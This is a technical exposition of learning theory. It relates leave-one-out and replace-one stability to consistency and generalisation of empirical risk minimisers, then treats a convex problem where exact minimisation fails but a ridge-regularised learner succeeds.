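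For large n, the LOO value of the parity rule settles near 0.45. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a lower bound of ¼, which is enough for their purpose. The rule still generalises under every distribution and is consistent, because it chooses between only two hypotheses and so uniform convergence holds. An algorithm can therefore generalise without being LOO stable.

### Converting removal into replacement

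For uniform stability the conversion is short. Suppose that removing any example from any sample of size n changes the loss at any point z by at most β. The samples S and S^(i) differ only in position i, so removing example i from either one leaves S^\i. By the triangle inequality,

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z)| ≤ |ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S^\i), z)| + |ℓ(A(S^\i), z) − ℓ(A(S^(i)), z)| ≤ 2β

The factor of 2 is unnecessary for the sample mean, whose constant at n = 10 is 0.19 for both removal and replacement, but it is necessary for some other algorithms. For example, suppose an algorithm predicts ½ + (heads − tails)/200 from up to 100 flips, and the loss is |h − z|. Removing a flip moves the prediction by 0.005, while turning a head into a tail moves it by 0.01.

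Replacement stability does not imply leave-one-out stability. For example, an algorithm can ignore its data and predict 0 when n is even and 1 when n is odd. Its replacement constant is 0 because replacing an example leaves n unchanged, but removing any example changes the loss at every point by 1.

For averaged notions the triangle inequality still works, but its two parts are different quantities. Measure the loss at z_i, and let β_cv be the cross-validation stability under replacement. The change from S to S^\i at z_i has mean size β_rem. The change from S^\i to S^(i) is measured at a point that belongs to neither sample, so its mean size is β_1. Hence, for symmetric algorithms,

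β_cv ≤ β_rem + β_1

Bousquet and Elisseeff bound both parts by β_rem, and conclude that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most √((M² + 12Mnβ_rem)/(2nδ)). The algorithm that alternates between memorising and inverting is a counterexample. It has β_rem = 0, so the printed bound tends to zero, but its gap is 1 at every even n. Its β_1 is 1, which the corrected inequality takes into account. With β_rem + β_1 in place of 2β_rem, their argument gives

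E G(S)² ≤ 3M·(β_rem + β_1) + M²/(2n)

This is a second way to fix the removal-based definition, and it adds one condition instead of two. That condition is strong, though, because it limits the change in loss at individual points, while β_exp allows the losses at different points to change in opposite directions as long as their average barely changes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe removal and replacement stability as incomparable in general, and the two alternating algorithms show that neither implies the other. The one that alternates between constants is perfectly stable under replacement and not at all stable under removal. The one that alternates between memorising and inverting has β_rem = 0 and β_cv = 1. Both results arise because replacement compares runs of the algorithm at one sample size, and the definition of A does not restrict how its behaviour at size n relates to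 its behaviour at size n − 1.

Less contrived algorithms also change with n, such as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' construction that uses only the first ⌊√n⌋ examples. With 100 examples it uses ten, so replacing example 57 has no effect. Removing example 57 leaves 99 examples, and the rule then uses only nine, so the output may change even though the rule never used example 57. Their theorem that every learnable problem has a stable AERM therefore relies on stability under replacement. They have a version for removal that uses on-average-LOO stability, but they left open whether the theorem holds with any stronger leave-one-out notion.

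## For empirical risk minimisers, stability and consistency coincide

Removing an example and replacing one can have unrelated effects if an algorithm behaves differently at sample sizes n and n − 1. Exact ERM is more constrained, because A(S) and A(S^\i) minimise sums of losses that differ in a single term. This makes leave-one-out stability, generalisation and consistency equivalent for exact minimisers, provided that each is required to hold under every distribution.

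### The loss at a removed example never falls

Let L_S(h) = n·R_S(h) be the total loss of h on the sample. For every h, L_S(h) is L_{S^\i}(h) plus ℓ(h, z_i). Applying this to A(S^\i) and to A(S) and subtracting gives

ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i) = [L_S(A(S^\i)) − L_S(A(S))] + [L_{S^\i}(A(S)) − L_{S^\i}(A(S^\i))]

If A is exact ERM, no hypothesis has a lower total loss on S than A(S), so the first bracket is at least 0. No hypothesis has a lower total loss on S^\i than A(S^\i), so the second is at least 0 too. Removing an example therefore never lowers the loss at that example. This is true for every sample and every way of breaking ties. The 2004 slides *Learning theory* call it the positivity property and build the equivalence theorem on it. (Rakhlin and colleagues print the inequality with its sign reversed, but their conclusions stand.)

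For an almost-minimiser, A(S) may exceed the lowest total loss on S by n·ε_n, and A(S^\i) may exceed the lowest total loss on S^\i by (n − 1)·ε_{n−1}. The same two brackets then give

ℓ(A(S^\i), z_i) − ℓ(A(S), z_i) ≥ −(n·ε_n + (n − 1)·ε_{n−1})

The right-hand side tends to zero only if the slack shrinks faster than 1/n. A slack of 1/n is too large. For example, the rule that returns z_1 if z_1 is unique in the sample, and 2 otherwise, has slack at most 1/n, but under a continuous distribution removing z_1 lowers the loss at z_1 from 1 to 0. The slides give no rate for the slack, but their argument holds if n·ε_n → 0.

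### Leave-one-out stability is almost exactly the mean gap

By the positivity property, the absolute value in the definition of LOO stability makes no difference for exact ERM. Its LOO value, the smallest ε for which the definition holds, is simply the average increase in loss at the removed example. Call this s_n, and let m_n be the mean of the lowest empirical risk on n examples. The earlier identity for signed changes then reads s_n = r_{n−1} − m_n. With g_n = r_n − m_n for the mean gap at size n, this becomes

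s_n = g_{n−1} − (m_n − m_{n−1})

The last bracket is small, and never negative:

- Averaging R_{S^\i}(A(S)) over i gives back R_S(A(S)). Since A(S^\i) does at least as well on S^\i as A(S) does, m_{n−1} ≤ m_n.
- If we try A(S^\i) on the full sample S, its mean empirical risk is ((n − 1)·m_{n−1} + r_{n−1})/n, which equals m_{n−1} + g_{n−1}/n. The minimiser on S does at least as well, so m_n ≤ m_{n−1} + g_{n−1}/n.

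Together these give

(1 − 1/n)·g_{n−1} ≤ s_n ≤ g_{n−1}

For the sample mean of ten fair flips, s_10 = 0.0528 lies between 0.05 and g_9 = 0.0556. The memorising rule attains the upper bound, since both quantities are 1. Majority vote on 100 fair flips attains the lower bound. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a looser version, in which the bound on the mean gap has an extra term of order M/n. The last line of their proof omits that term, but the omission does not affect the limit.

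So for exact ERM, LOO stability under a given distribution is equivalent to a vanishing mean gap. We still have to connect the mean gap to the typical gap and to consistency.

### The gap is rarely far below zero

For a general algorithm, a mean gap of zero can hide large gaps of both signs, but the gap of an empirical risk minimiser is rarely far below zero. The proof uses the earlier split of R(A(S)) − R(h) into three parts, with a fixed h that satisfies R(h) ≤ R* + η. The difference being split is then at least −η, and rearranging gives

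G(S) ≥ [R(h) − R_S(h)] − Δ(S) − η

The bracket involves one fixed hypothesis, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it, however large the class is. For exact ERM, Δ(S) = 0, and letting η tend to zero gives

P(G(S) < −ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²/M²)

With M = 1 and n = 1,000, the gap is above −0.039 on at least 95% of samples. The gap has no such limit on the positive side, as the memorising rule shows.

To bound the mean absolute gap, write |G| as G plus twice the negative part of G. The negative part is at most the positive part of R_S(h) − R(h), plus Δ(S) + η. Since R_S(h) − R(h) has mean zero and standard deviation at most M/(2√n), its positive part has mean at most M/(4√n). Therefore

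E|G(S)| ≤ E G(S) + 2·E Δ(S) + M/(2√n)

Rakhlin and colleagues use this argument to show that, for ERM, the mean gap tends to zero if and only if the gap tends to zero in probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend it to AERMs, with 2M in place of M/2. Here the average slack only has to tend to zero, however slowly, which is a much weaker condition on the slack than the positivity property requires.

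The 1/√n term is necessary. If "always heads" is the only hypothesis in the class and the coin is fair, ERM has a mean gap of 0 but a mean absolute gap of about 0.40/√n, compared with the bound of 0.50/√n.

### From consistency back to stability

An earlier inequality bounds the mean excess risk of exact ERM by its mean gap, so generalisation implies consistency under any single distribution. The converse is false for a single distribution, since under the uniform distribution the memorising rule, in its original class, has excess risk 0 but a gap of 1. In their 2004 memo, Rakhlin and colleagues state that average replace-one stability is necessary and sufficient for both generalisation and consistency of ERM. They prove this for generalisation, but the claim about consistency is correct only if it means universal consistency.

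Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use universality in a way that doesn't involve the size of the class. The mean gap of exact ERM is its mean excess risk plus R* − E inf R_S, so they must show that the lowest empirical risk is not far below R* on average. Suppose A is universally consistent, with mean excess risk at most ε_cons(n) under every distribution.

1. Draw k examples from S with replacement, call them T, and train on T. As in the earlier proof about random subsamples, S plays the part of the unknown distribution, so the average of R_S(A(T)) over the draw is at most inf R_S + ε_cons(k).
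2. With probability at least 1 − k(k − 1)/(2n), the draw contains no repeats. T is then an ordinary sample of k independent examples from D, and the other n − k examples in S are a fresh test of A(T). Its mean loss on them is at least R*.
3. The k examples in T make up a fraction k/n of S. Allowing for them and for repeats, the mean of R_S(A(T)) is at least R* − M·k(k + 1)/(2n).

Steps 1 and 3 together give

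R* − E inf R_S ≤ ε_cons(k) + M·k(k + 1)/(2n)

If k is about n^(1/4), both terms go to zero as n grows, and so does the mean gap. But the conversion gives a loose bound. For the sample mean of a coin of unknown bias, ε_cons(k) = 1/(4k). With n = 10,000 and k = 10, the bound on the mean gap is 0.031, while the true gap for a fair coin is 0.00005.

The memorising rule fails at step 1. Under the uniform distribution on n distinct points, some function in its class makes no mistakes, but after training on k draws the rule is still wrong on at least n − k of the points. The rule is consistent under continuous distributions but not under these discrete ones.

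The three steps also apply when A is not ERM. So if a problem has a universally consistent algorithm, the lowest empirical risk converges to R* under every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this as a test for unlearnable problems. If there is a distribution under which ERM is consistent but does not generalise, then no algorithm is universally consistent for that problem.

### What the equivalence theorems cover

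For a bounded loss and exact ERM, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that the following are equivalent:

- universal LOO stability
- universal consistency
- universal generalisation

"Universal" means the same rate of convergence holds for all distributions. The theorem covers any example space and any bounded loss, including problems other than prediction.

An older theorem is stronger but applies to a narrower range of problems. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues first announced in *Statistical Learning* (2002) that a form of stability is necessary and sufficient for the consistency of ERM. The published version, *Learning theory*, followed in 2006. The version in the 2004 slides adds uniform convergence to the equivalent properties, under the name "uniform Glivenko–Cantelli". Its stability condition combines the three removal conditions, which concern the loss at the removed example,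 the expected risk and the empirical risk.

For exact ERM, the condition at the removed example is enough. Rakhlin and colleagues show that removing one example changes the lowest empirical risk by at most M/(n − 1). The stability of the expected risk does not follow directly from the definition of ERM, although the slides treat it as if it does. One counterexample is an algorithm that uses the memorising rule's class with the constant function 1 added, memorises when n is odd and returns the constant when n is even. This is exact ERM for data labelled 1, but its expected risk alternates between 1 and 0. The algorithm is not LOO stable either, so it does not contradict the theorem. If ERM is universally consistent, A(S) and A(S^\i) both have expected risk close to R*, so the expected risk is stable.

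The main criticism of the older theorem concerns its proof that stability is necessary, which relies on the result that ERM is universally consistent exactly when uniform convergence holds. This result is false in the general setting. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that it is a theorem about supervised classification and regression, so the proof establishes the necessity of stability only in settings where uniform convergence already determines which problems are learnable.

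A simple counterexample due to Vladimir Vapnik starts with any class for which uniform convergence fails, rescales its losses to lie between ½ and 1, and adds one hypothesis with loss 0 on every example. ERM always returns the new hypothesis, so it is perfectly stable and has excess risk 0, even though the rest of the class still violates uniform convergence. With the 0–1 loss of binary classification, no new hypothesis can beat a rich class on every example.

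Vapnik regarded such cases as trivial and excluded them with a stricter definition of consistency. It requires that, for every threshold c, the lowest empirical risk among hypotheses with R(h) ≥ c converge to the lowest expected risk among them. For a given distribution, this strict consistency is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, meaning that sup_h [R(h) − R_S(h)] tends to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that strict consistency also excludes nontrivial problems, including convex problems where ERM learns even though no hypothesis dominates the others.

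The criticism does not affect the link between stability and consistency, because the resampling argument proves that link without using uniform convergence. In the general setting, uniform convergence is no longer equivalent to the other properties.

### Stability when several hypotheses are nearly best

The equivalence theorem concerns the loss at the removed example, not whether removing it can make ERM choose a very different hypothesis. In 2004 Mukherjee and colleagues conjectured that ERM is L1 stable whenever uniform convergence holds. Caponnetto and Rakhlin proved this for Donsker classes, whose scaled errors are jointly close to Gaussian in large samples.

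The proof rests on their theorem that the diameter of the set of almost-minimisers shrinks. The class can be covered with finitely many small balls. If two almost-minimisers are far apart, they lie in balls with distant centres, and the lowest empirical risks over those two balls differ by no more than the slack. After multiplication by √n, this means that a nearly Gaussian process has almost equal extreme values over two distant balls. The probability of this is at most proportional to √n times the slack, plus an error from the Gaussian approximation. Both terms tend to zero if the slack shrinks faster than 1/√n. Since there are only finitely many pairs of balls, the probability that any two almost-minimisers are far apart also tends to zero.

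L1 stability follows because an exact minimiser on S^\i is an almost-minimiser on S with slack at most M/n. By the same reasoning, Caponnetto and Rakhlin show that the returned hypothesis changes less and less as n grows, even if the number of examples added or removed also grows, provided it grows more slowly than √n. They left the conjecture open for real-valued classes that have uniform convergence but are not Donsker.

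The explicit rates are slow. They hold when the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the class grows at most like (1/ε)^V and the error of the Gaussian approximation shrinks at the rate n^(−α). For exact minimisers, the diameter then shrinks faster than n^(−γ) for every γ below α/(3(2V + 1)). With V = 1 and α = ½, the limit on γ is 1/18, so halving the guaranteed diameter takes more than 260,000 times as many examples. The expected risks converge much faster. For classes of finite VC dimension, under the same kind of approximation, the expected risks of any two almost-minimisers differ by an amount of smaller order than 1/√n, which is less than the error in estimating either one from the sample.

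Their result also shows that, over Donsker classes, LOO stability holds with more slack than the positivity property suggests. Let A be a symmetric algorithm whose slack shrinks faster than 1/√n. For a block B of about n^(1/4) examples, let h_B be the hypothesis that A returns on the remaining examples.

1. For each example z_i in B, the hypotheses A(S), A(S^\i) and h_B are all close to each other in mean absolute loss difference under D, because the samples differ in far fewer than √n examples.
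2. Neither A(S^\i) nor h_B depends on z_i, so their losses at z_i are close on average.
3. A(S) does depend on z_i. But the absolute differences between losses in a bounded Donsker class obey a uniform law of large numbers, so the average difference between A(S) and h_B over the block is close to the average under D, which is small.

By the triangle inequality, the loss at a removed example changes little on average over the block, and by symmetry this is true of every example. LOO stability therefore doesn't require the slack to shrink faster than 1/n; only the sign argument does. A slack of order 1/√n is too large, though, since the parity rule has that much and is not LOO stable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' claim that every universally consistent AERM in supervised classification is LOO stable therefore needs a condition on the slack. They present the parity rule as a phenomenon of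 the general setting, but it predicts a binary label under 0–1 loss, so it is also a classifier, one whose inputs carry no information.

### One best hypothesis or several

When several hypotheses are equally good, ERM can still be stable, but its stability improves more slowly with n. With a finite class and 0–1 loss, the cross-validation stability of ERM is the probability that replacing an example changes the loss at the new example. Kutin and Niyogi proved that this probability falls exponentially with n if a single hypothesis has the lowest expected risk. They conjectured that with several best hypotheses, a stronger form of stability could not improve faster than 1/√n. Rubinstein and Simma (2010) proved the conjecture in *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization in the Presence of Multiple Risk Minimizers*, and showed that even cross-validation stability is then of exact order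 1/√n.

The proof treats switches among the best hypotheses separately from switches to or from worse ones. Let ε be the difference in expected risk between the best hypotheses and the next best. By a Chernoff bound, ERM returns a hypothesis that is not among the best with probability at most |H|·exp(−ε²n/2). For a thousand hypotheses with ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, this is about 2 × 10^(−19). Switches among the best hypotheses are far more common. Two equally good classifiers must each be right on half of the examples where they disagree, so the difference between their error counts behaves like a fair random walk. The walk is within one step of zero with probability of order 1/√n, and replacing one training example can then reverse the choice.

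Majority vote on a coin shows both cases. By the same reasoning as for 101 fair flips, if n is odd and the coin has probability p of heads, a replacement changes the vote with probability

C(n − 1, (n − 1)/2) · (p(1 − p))^((n−1)/2) · 2p(1 − p)

| Flips | p = 0.5 | p = 0.51 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.040 | 0.039 | 0.0050 |
| 1,001 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 1.7 × 10^(−11) |
| 10,001 | 0.0040 | 0.00054 | 9 × 10^(−92) |

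When p = 0.51, "always heads" is the unique best hypothesis, so the exponential rate applies in the limit. But the exponential decline begins only once n is large compared with 1/(2p − 1)², which is 2,500 here, so at a thousand flips the coin still behaves much like a fair one.

Rubinstein and Simma point out that irrelevant features can create several best classifiers, and take the slow rate as an argument for removing such features before training. The slow rate gives only limited support for this, because switching between two best hypotheses does not change the expected risk. For a fair coin, the majority vote has excess risk 0 on every sample, and even a fixed prediction typically has a gap of order 1/√n from sampling noise alone.

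The slower rate does matter for guarantees that must hold with very high probability. Kutin and Niyogi prove that the gap of ERM has an exponentially small tail if the loss at a new example changes by at most order 1/n, except with exponentially small probability. A finite class with one best hypothesis meets this condition. If there are two or more best hypotheses, the exceptional probability is of order 1/√n, so the theorem does not apply.

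## Where exact minimisation fails and a stable almost-minimiser learns

A problem is learnable if some algorithm is consistent under every distribution, at a rate that holds for all of them. In binary classification, as Villa and colleagues recount, if any algorithm can learn a class under the 0–1 loss, ERM can learn it too. This is false for general losses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues constructed a convex problem on which exact minimisation fails however large the sample, but which a stable rule can learn by almost minimising the empirical risk.

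### A coordinate missing from every example

The task is to estimate a vector from incomplete observations. Each example is a pair z = (x, α), where x is a vector of length at most 1 with d coordinates, and α is a list of d zeros and ones that marks the coordinates that count. A hypothesis h is also a vector of length at most 1, and its loss is its distance from x over the marked coordinates:

ℓ(h, z) = √(Σ_j α[j]·(h[j] − x[j])²)

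Let x be 0 in every example, and let fair coin flips decide the marks. The best hypothesis is h = 0, with expected risk 0. A given coordinate stays unmarked in all n examples with probability 2^(−n), so with d = 2^n coordinates, at least one stays unmarked with probability more than 0.63. When this happens, let j be such a coordinate, and let e_j be the vector with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. The loss of e_j is α[j], which is 0 on every training example and 1 on a new example with probability ½. So e_j is an exact minimiser, with empirical risk 0 and expected risk ½.

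For ten examples, 1,024 coordinates are enough, but a hundred examples require about 10^30. With infinitely many coordinates, for every n, some coordinate almost surely remains unmarked after n examples.

The hypothesis 0 also has empirical risk 0, so a tie-breaking rule that happened to choose it would avoid the trouble. In the infinite-dimensional version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the empirical minimiser unique by adding 0.01·Σ_j 2^(−j)·(h[j] − 1)² to the loss. Moving an unmarked coordinate towards 1 lowers the empirical risk of any hypothesis shorter than 1, so the minimiser has length exactly 1. On a new example, the sum under the square root is then at most 1, so the root is at least as large as the sum. The mean of the sum is ½·‖h‖² = ½, where ‖h‖ is the length of h. The minimiser therefore has expected risk at least ½, while h = 0 has expected risk 0.01.

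In *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Burla and Livni (2026) note two limitations of the example. It requires a dimension exponential in n, and some hypotheses with exponentially small slack still do well on new data. In some versions, h = 0 is one of these hypotheses.

### Trading slack for stability

Ridge-regularised ERM returns the hypothesis in H that minimises

J_S(h) = R_S(h) + (λ/2)·‖h‖²

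for some λ > 0. Suppose H is a closed convex set of vectors no longer than B, and the loss is convex in h and L-Lipschitz, meaning that |ℓ(h, z) − ℓ(g, z)| ≤ L·‖h − g‖ for all h, g and z. The penalty makes J_S strongly convex: it curves upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)·‖h‖² does. If h minimises J_S, every other hypothesis g in H then satisfies

J_S(g) − J_S(h) ≥ (λ/2)·‖g − h‖²

This inequality gives uniform stability in four steps. Let h = A(S) and g = A(S^(i)), and let t be the distance between them.

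1. The objectives for S and S^(i) have the same penalty and differ in a single loss. Hence J_S(g) − J_S(h) equals J_{S^(i)}(g) − J_{S^(i)}(h) plus (1/n)·[ℓ(g, z_i) − ℓ(h, z_i)] plus (1/n)·[ℓ(h, z_i′) − ℓ(g, z_i′)].
2. Since g minimises J_{S^(i)}, the difference J_{S^(i)}(g) − J_{S^(i)}(h) is at most 0. Each square bracket is at most L·t. So J_S(g) − J_S(h) ≤ 2Lt/n.
3. By strong convexity the same quantity is at least (λ/2)·t². Dividing by t gives t ≤ 4L/(λn).
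4. A move of length t changes the loss at any point by at most L·t, so β ≤ 4L²/(λn).

The second step bounds the difference at g by 0, but strong convexity also applies there and gives the tighter bound −(λ/2)·t². Avetisyan, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Data Science*, use strong convexity at both minimisers and halve the constant to 2L²/(λn).

The cost of the penalty is slack in the original empirical risk. For every h in H, J_S(A(S)) ≤ J_S(h), and therefore

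R_S(A(S)) ≤ R_S(h) + (λ/2)·(‖h‖² − ‖A(S)‖²) ≤ R_S(h) + λB²/2

So the slack is at most λB²/2 on every sample, and if λ tends to zero as n grows, the rule is always an AERM.

Stability and slack together bound the excess risk of any algorithm. As the discussion of almost-minimisers showed, the mean excess risk is at most the mean gap plus the mean slack. The replace-one identity bounds the mean gap by the average replace-one stability ε_stable, so

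E R(A(S)) − R* ≤ ε_stable + E Δ(S)

This is the consistency half of Theorem 8 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues. It holds under each distribution separately and needs no assumption about the size of H. For the ridge rule it becomes

E R(A(S)) − R* ≤ 4L²/(λn) + λB²/2

A larger λ makes the rule more stable but increases its slack. The sum of the stability and slack terms is smallest when they are equal, at λ = 2√2·L/(B√n), and the bound is then 2√2·LB/√n. With L = B = 1 and n = 10,000, λ is 0.028, each term is 0.014, and the mean excess risk is at most 0.028. The sharper stability constant lowers this bound to 2LB/√n, or 0.02. The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates, so it also covers the infinite-dimensional problem on which ERM fails. In that problem, the penalty keeps an unmarked coordinate j at 0.02·2^(−j)/(λ + 0.02·2^(−j)), which is practically 0 for the large j that tend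 to stay unmarked.

λ affects the rate, but a wide range of values works. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues use the penalty (20/√n)·‖h‖² in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting*, which corresponds to λ = 0.4 at n = 10,000. With L = B = 1, the stability term is 0.001, but the bound on the slack is 0.2.

A computer usually minimises J_S only approximately. If its solution has a J_S value within ζ of the minimum, strong convexity puts that solution within √(2ζ/λ) of the exact minimiser, so their expected risks differ by at most L·√(2ζ/λ). Avetisyan and colleagues use this step to transfer guarantees to approximate solutions. Keeping the difference below 0.001 in the example requires ζ of about 1.4 × 10^(−8). The rule can tolerate a slack of 0.014 in R_S, but this argument requires a million times more accuracy in J_S.

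### Why the penalty is not a smaller class in disguise

Exact minimisation over a smaller ball ‖h‖ ≤ r still fails here, so the norm penalty cannot be working in the way textbooks often describe, by restricting the search to short vectors, for which uniform convergence holds. If x is always 0, exact minimisation may return r·e_j for an unmarked coordinate j, with expected risk r/2. If x is always e_1, every vector in the smaller ball has expected risk at least (1 − r)/2. The lowest expected risk over the full ball is 0 in both cases, so for any r the excess risk can be at least ¼ for one of the two distributions. The ridge rule, which involves no choice of r, returns exactly 0 when x is always 0, and exactly e_1 when x is always e_1, provided the share of examples that mark coordinate 1 is at least λ.

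Uniform convergence also fails for the penalised loss. When x is always 0, the vector t·e_j has empirical penalised risk λt²/2 and expected penalised risk t/2 + λt²/2. The difference is t/2, which is ½ at t = 1 for every n. Restricting the class to vectors near the optimum does not help, however close to it they must be, because the largest t allowed still gives a difference of t/2 for every n.

The same vectors show that Vapnik's strict consistency, which was meant to exclude only trivial problems, fails here. With λ = ½ and a positive threshold c of at most ½, the vector 2c·e_j has expected penalised risk c + c² and empirical penalised risk c². Among hypotheses with expected risk at least c, the lowest empirical risk is therefore at most c² for every n, so it cannot converge to the lowest expected risk, which is at least c. Minimising the penalised risk still learns this problem, and the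 problem is not trivial, because no single hypothesis is best on every example.

### Every learnable problem has a stable AERM

The ridge rule is one example of a stable AERM. By Theorem 7 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a problem is learnable if and only if it has a universal AERM with uniform replace-one stability. If such a rule exists, the bound by stability plus slack shows that the problem is learnable. For the converse, we start with a universally consistent algorithm A, whose mean excess risk is at most ε_cons(n), and build a rule A′ that runs A on the first ⌊√n⌋ examples.

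1. Replacing any of the later examples has no effect, so the average change in loss over the n possible replacements is at most M/√n.
2. The mean excess risk of A′ is at most ε_cons(⌊√n⌋).
3. To bound the slack, write out the four risks involved. For any rule, Δ(S) = [R(A(S)) − R*] − G(S) + [R* − inf R_S]. For A′, the first bracket has mean at most ε_cons(⌊√n⌋), and the mean gap is at most M/√n in absolute value. The resampling argument from the discussion of ERM shows that the mean of the last bracket tends to zero, because the problem is learnable.

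So A′ is stable and a universal AERM. The guaranteed rate is poor, because the resampling step trains A on only roughly n^(1/4) draws from the sample. The published bound on the slack is 3·ε_cons(n^(1/4)) + 8M/√n. If A learns at the rate 1/√n and M = 1, the bound exceeds 1 at n = 10,000, which makes it vacuous. The first term alone doesn't fall to 0.1 until n reaches about 6.6 × 10^11.

Randomisation gives a stronger conclusion and a better rate. Running A on a random subsample of ⌊√n⌋ examples gives a uniformly stable rule with slack at most 2·ε_cons(⌊√n⌋) on every sample (see the discussion of symmetry). In the same example, the slack is at most 0.2. This leads to Theorem 23, which states that a problem is learnable if and only if it has a possibly randomised rule that is always an AERM and uniformly stable. For convex problems, averaging the random hypotheses makes the rule deterministic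 again. The ridge rule is already deterministic, and its slack at this sample size is at most 0.014, so much of the loss in rate comes from assuming nothing about the problem except that it is learnable.

### Small slack, consistency and generalisation

Moving the terms of the slack formula around gives

R(A(S)) − R* = G(S) + Δ(S) − [R* − inf R_S]

In a learnable problem, the bracket tends to zero in mean absolute value under every distribution. If two of the other three terms also tend to zero, so does the third. Therefore, for a learnable problem and any distribution, an algorithm that satisfies any two of the conditions of being an AERM, being consistent and generalising also satisfies the third (Corollary 19 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues).

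Learnability is essential, as their Example 1 shows. It is the memorising rule's problem in different notation. The hypotheses are the finite subsets of [0, 1], and the loss is 1 if z lies outside h and 0 otherwise. Under a continuous distribution, returning the sample minimises the empirical risk exactly and is consistent, but it does not generalise. No algorithm can learn this problem. To see why, let D be uniform on 2n points drawn at random from [0, 1]. Some hypothesis contains all 2n points, so R* = 0. A sample of n draws from D includes at most n of these points, and the algorithm's output has probability zero of containing any of the others, so its expected risk is at least ½.

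Example 2 reverses the loss, which is now 1 if z lies inside h. The empty set has loss 0 on everything, so the problem is trivially learnable. One algorithm for this problem returns the sample itself unless some value occurs twice, in which case it returns the empty set. Under a continuous distribution there are no repeats, so the algorithm's output has loss 1 on every training example and loss 0 on every new one. Its slack is therefore 1 and its gap is −1. Replacing an example always raises the loss at the new example from 0 to 1, so the algorithm fails even average replace-one stability.

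The rule is still universally consistent. It errs on a new draw only if the first n draws are all different and draw n + 1 matches one of them, which means that exactly one pair among the n + 1 draws matches and that pair includes the last draw. When exactly one pair matches, it is equally likely to be any of the pairs because the draws are exchangeable, so it includes the last draw with probability 2/(n + 1). The mean excess risk is therefore at most 2/(n + 1) under every distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a slower rate, of order log(n/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ.

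| Rule and problem | AERM | Consistent | Generalises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge rule, convex problem | yes | yes | yes |
| Exact ERM, convex problem with a unique minimiser | yes | no | no |
| Constant rule, most problems | no | no | yes |
| Return the sample unless a value repeats (Example 2) | no | yes | no |
| Return the sample, continuous distribution (Example 1, not learnable) | yes | yes | no |

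Stability therefore characterises which problems are learnable, but not which algorithms learn them. Someone who wants a learning rule whose training loss is also an accurate estimate of its expected risk can consider only AERMs, as long as they choose carefully among them.

### A learner for every learnable problem

Theorem 23 suggests a way to find a suitable rule automatically. For a given n, consider all symmetric rules that map a sample of n examples to a probability distribution over H. Give each rule a score: its largest slack on any sample, plus the largest change in its loss at any point when one example is replaced. Then choose the rule with the lowest score and run it on the data. (If no rule attains the lowest score, one with nearly the lowest will do.)

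The random subsampling rule has a score of at most 2·ε_cons(⌊√n⌋) + M/√n. The chosen rule scores no higher, and its mean excess risk is at most its score, so this one procedure learns every learnable problem without requiring knowledge of the consistent algorithm A. Theorem 25 of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gives a looser guarantee of 4·ε_cons(⌊√n⌋) + 8M/√n, partly because they bound the slack and the stability separately by the whole score.

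For the coin with hypotheses "heads" and "tails", we can carry out the search by hand. A symmetric rule is a list of probabilities of predicting heads, one for each possible number of heads in the sample. Suppose replacing one flip can change this probability by at most s. Since heads and tails play the same role, we can take the probability to be ½ on a balanced sample, and the slack is lowest if the probability then rises by s with each extra head until it reaches 1. The largest slack is about 1/(8sn), and it occurs a quarter of the way in from either edge of the band where the rule randomises. The score s + 1/(8sn) is lowest at s = 1/√(8n), where it equals 1/√(2n). The best rule is therefore a majority vote that randomises near a tie. For 10,000 flips, it moves from certain tails to certain heads as the number of heads rises by about 283, and its mean excess risk is at most 0.0071 for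 every coin.

The search is infeasible for almost anything larger. If each example is a single byte, there are about 10^90 samples of size 100, even ignoring order, and a rule must assign a distribution over H to each. Scoring one rule requires checking every sample, every replacement and every test point. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues regard the procedure as regularised ERM over learning rules instead of hypotheses, with instability as the penalty. They left open whether some regularised ERM over hypotheses can always replace it.

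### How many examples exact minimisation needs

In finite dimension d, ERM does learn convex Lipschitz problems, since uniform convergence holds. Vitaly Feldman showed in 2016 that, for L = B = 1, guaranteeing an excess risk of ε for every exact minimiser requires at least on the order of d/ε + 1/ε² examples. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that this many are also enough, up to logarithmic factors. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024) notes that the upper bound also holds for almost-minimisers whose slack is at most a small multiple of ε.

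Cheng, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Stochastic Optimization with Integer Variables*, set the rates for different guarantees side by side. At a fixed confidence level, and leaving out constants, they are:

| What must succeed | Examples needed | d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| The best algorithm | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| Every exact minimiser | d/ε + 1/ε² | 100 million |
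| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | 10 billion |

Uniform convergence here applies to losses shifted to be 0 at h = 0. Without this shift, adding the same random constant to every hypothesis's loss would prevent uniform convergence but not affect learning. The ridge bound of 2√2/√n guarantees a mean excess risk of at most 0.01 with 80,000 examples.

The advantage depends on convexity. Cheng and colleagues prove that when the losses on the same ball are Lipschitz but need not be convex, all three rows become d/ε², so in the worst case no algorithm beats ERM by more than a constant factor. This fits the stability argument, which needs the penalised objective to be strongly convex. A small ridge penalty cannot ensure strong convexity if the loss curves downwards.

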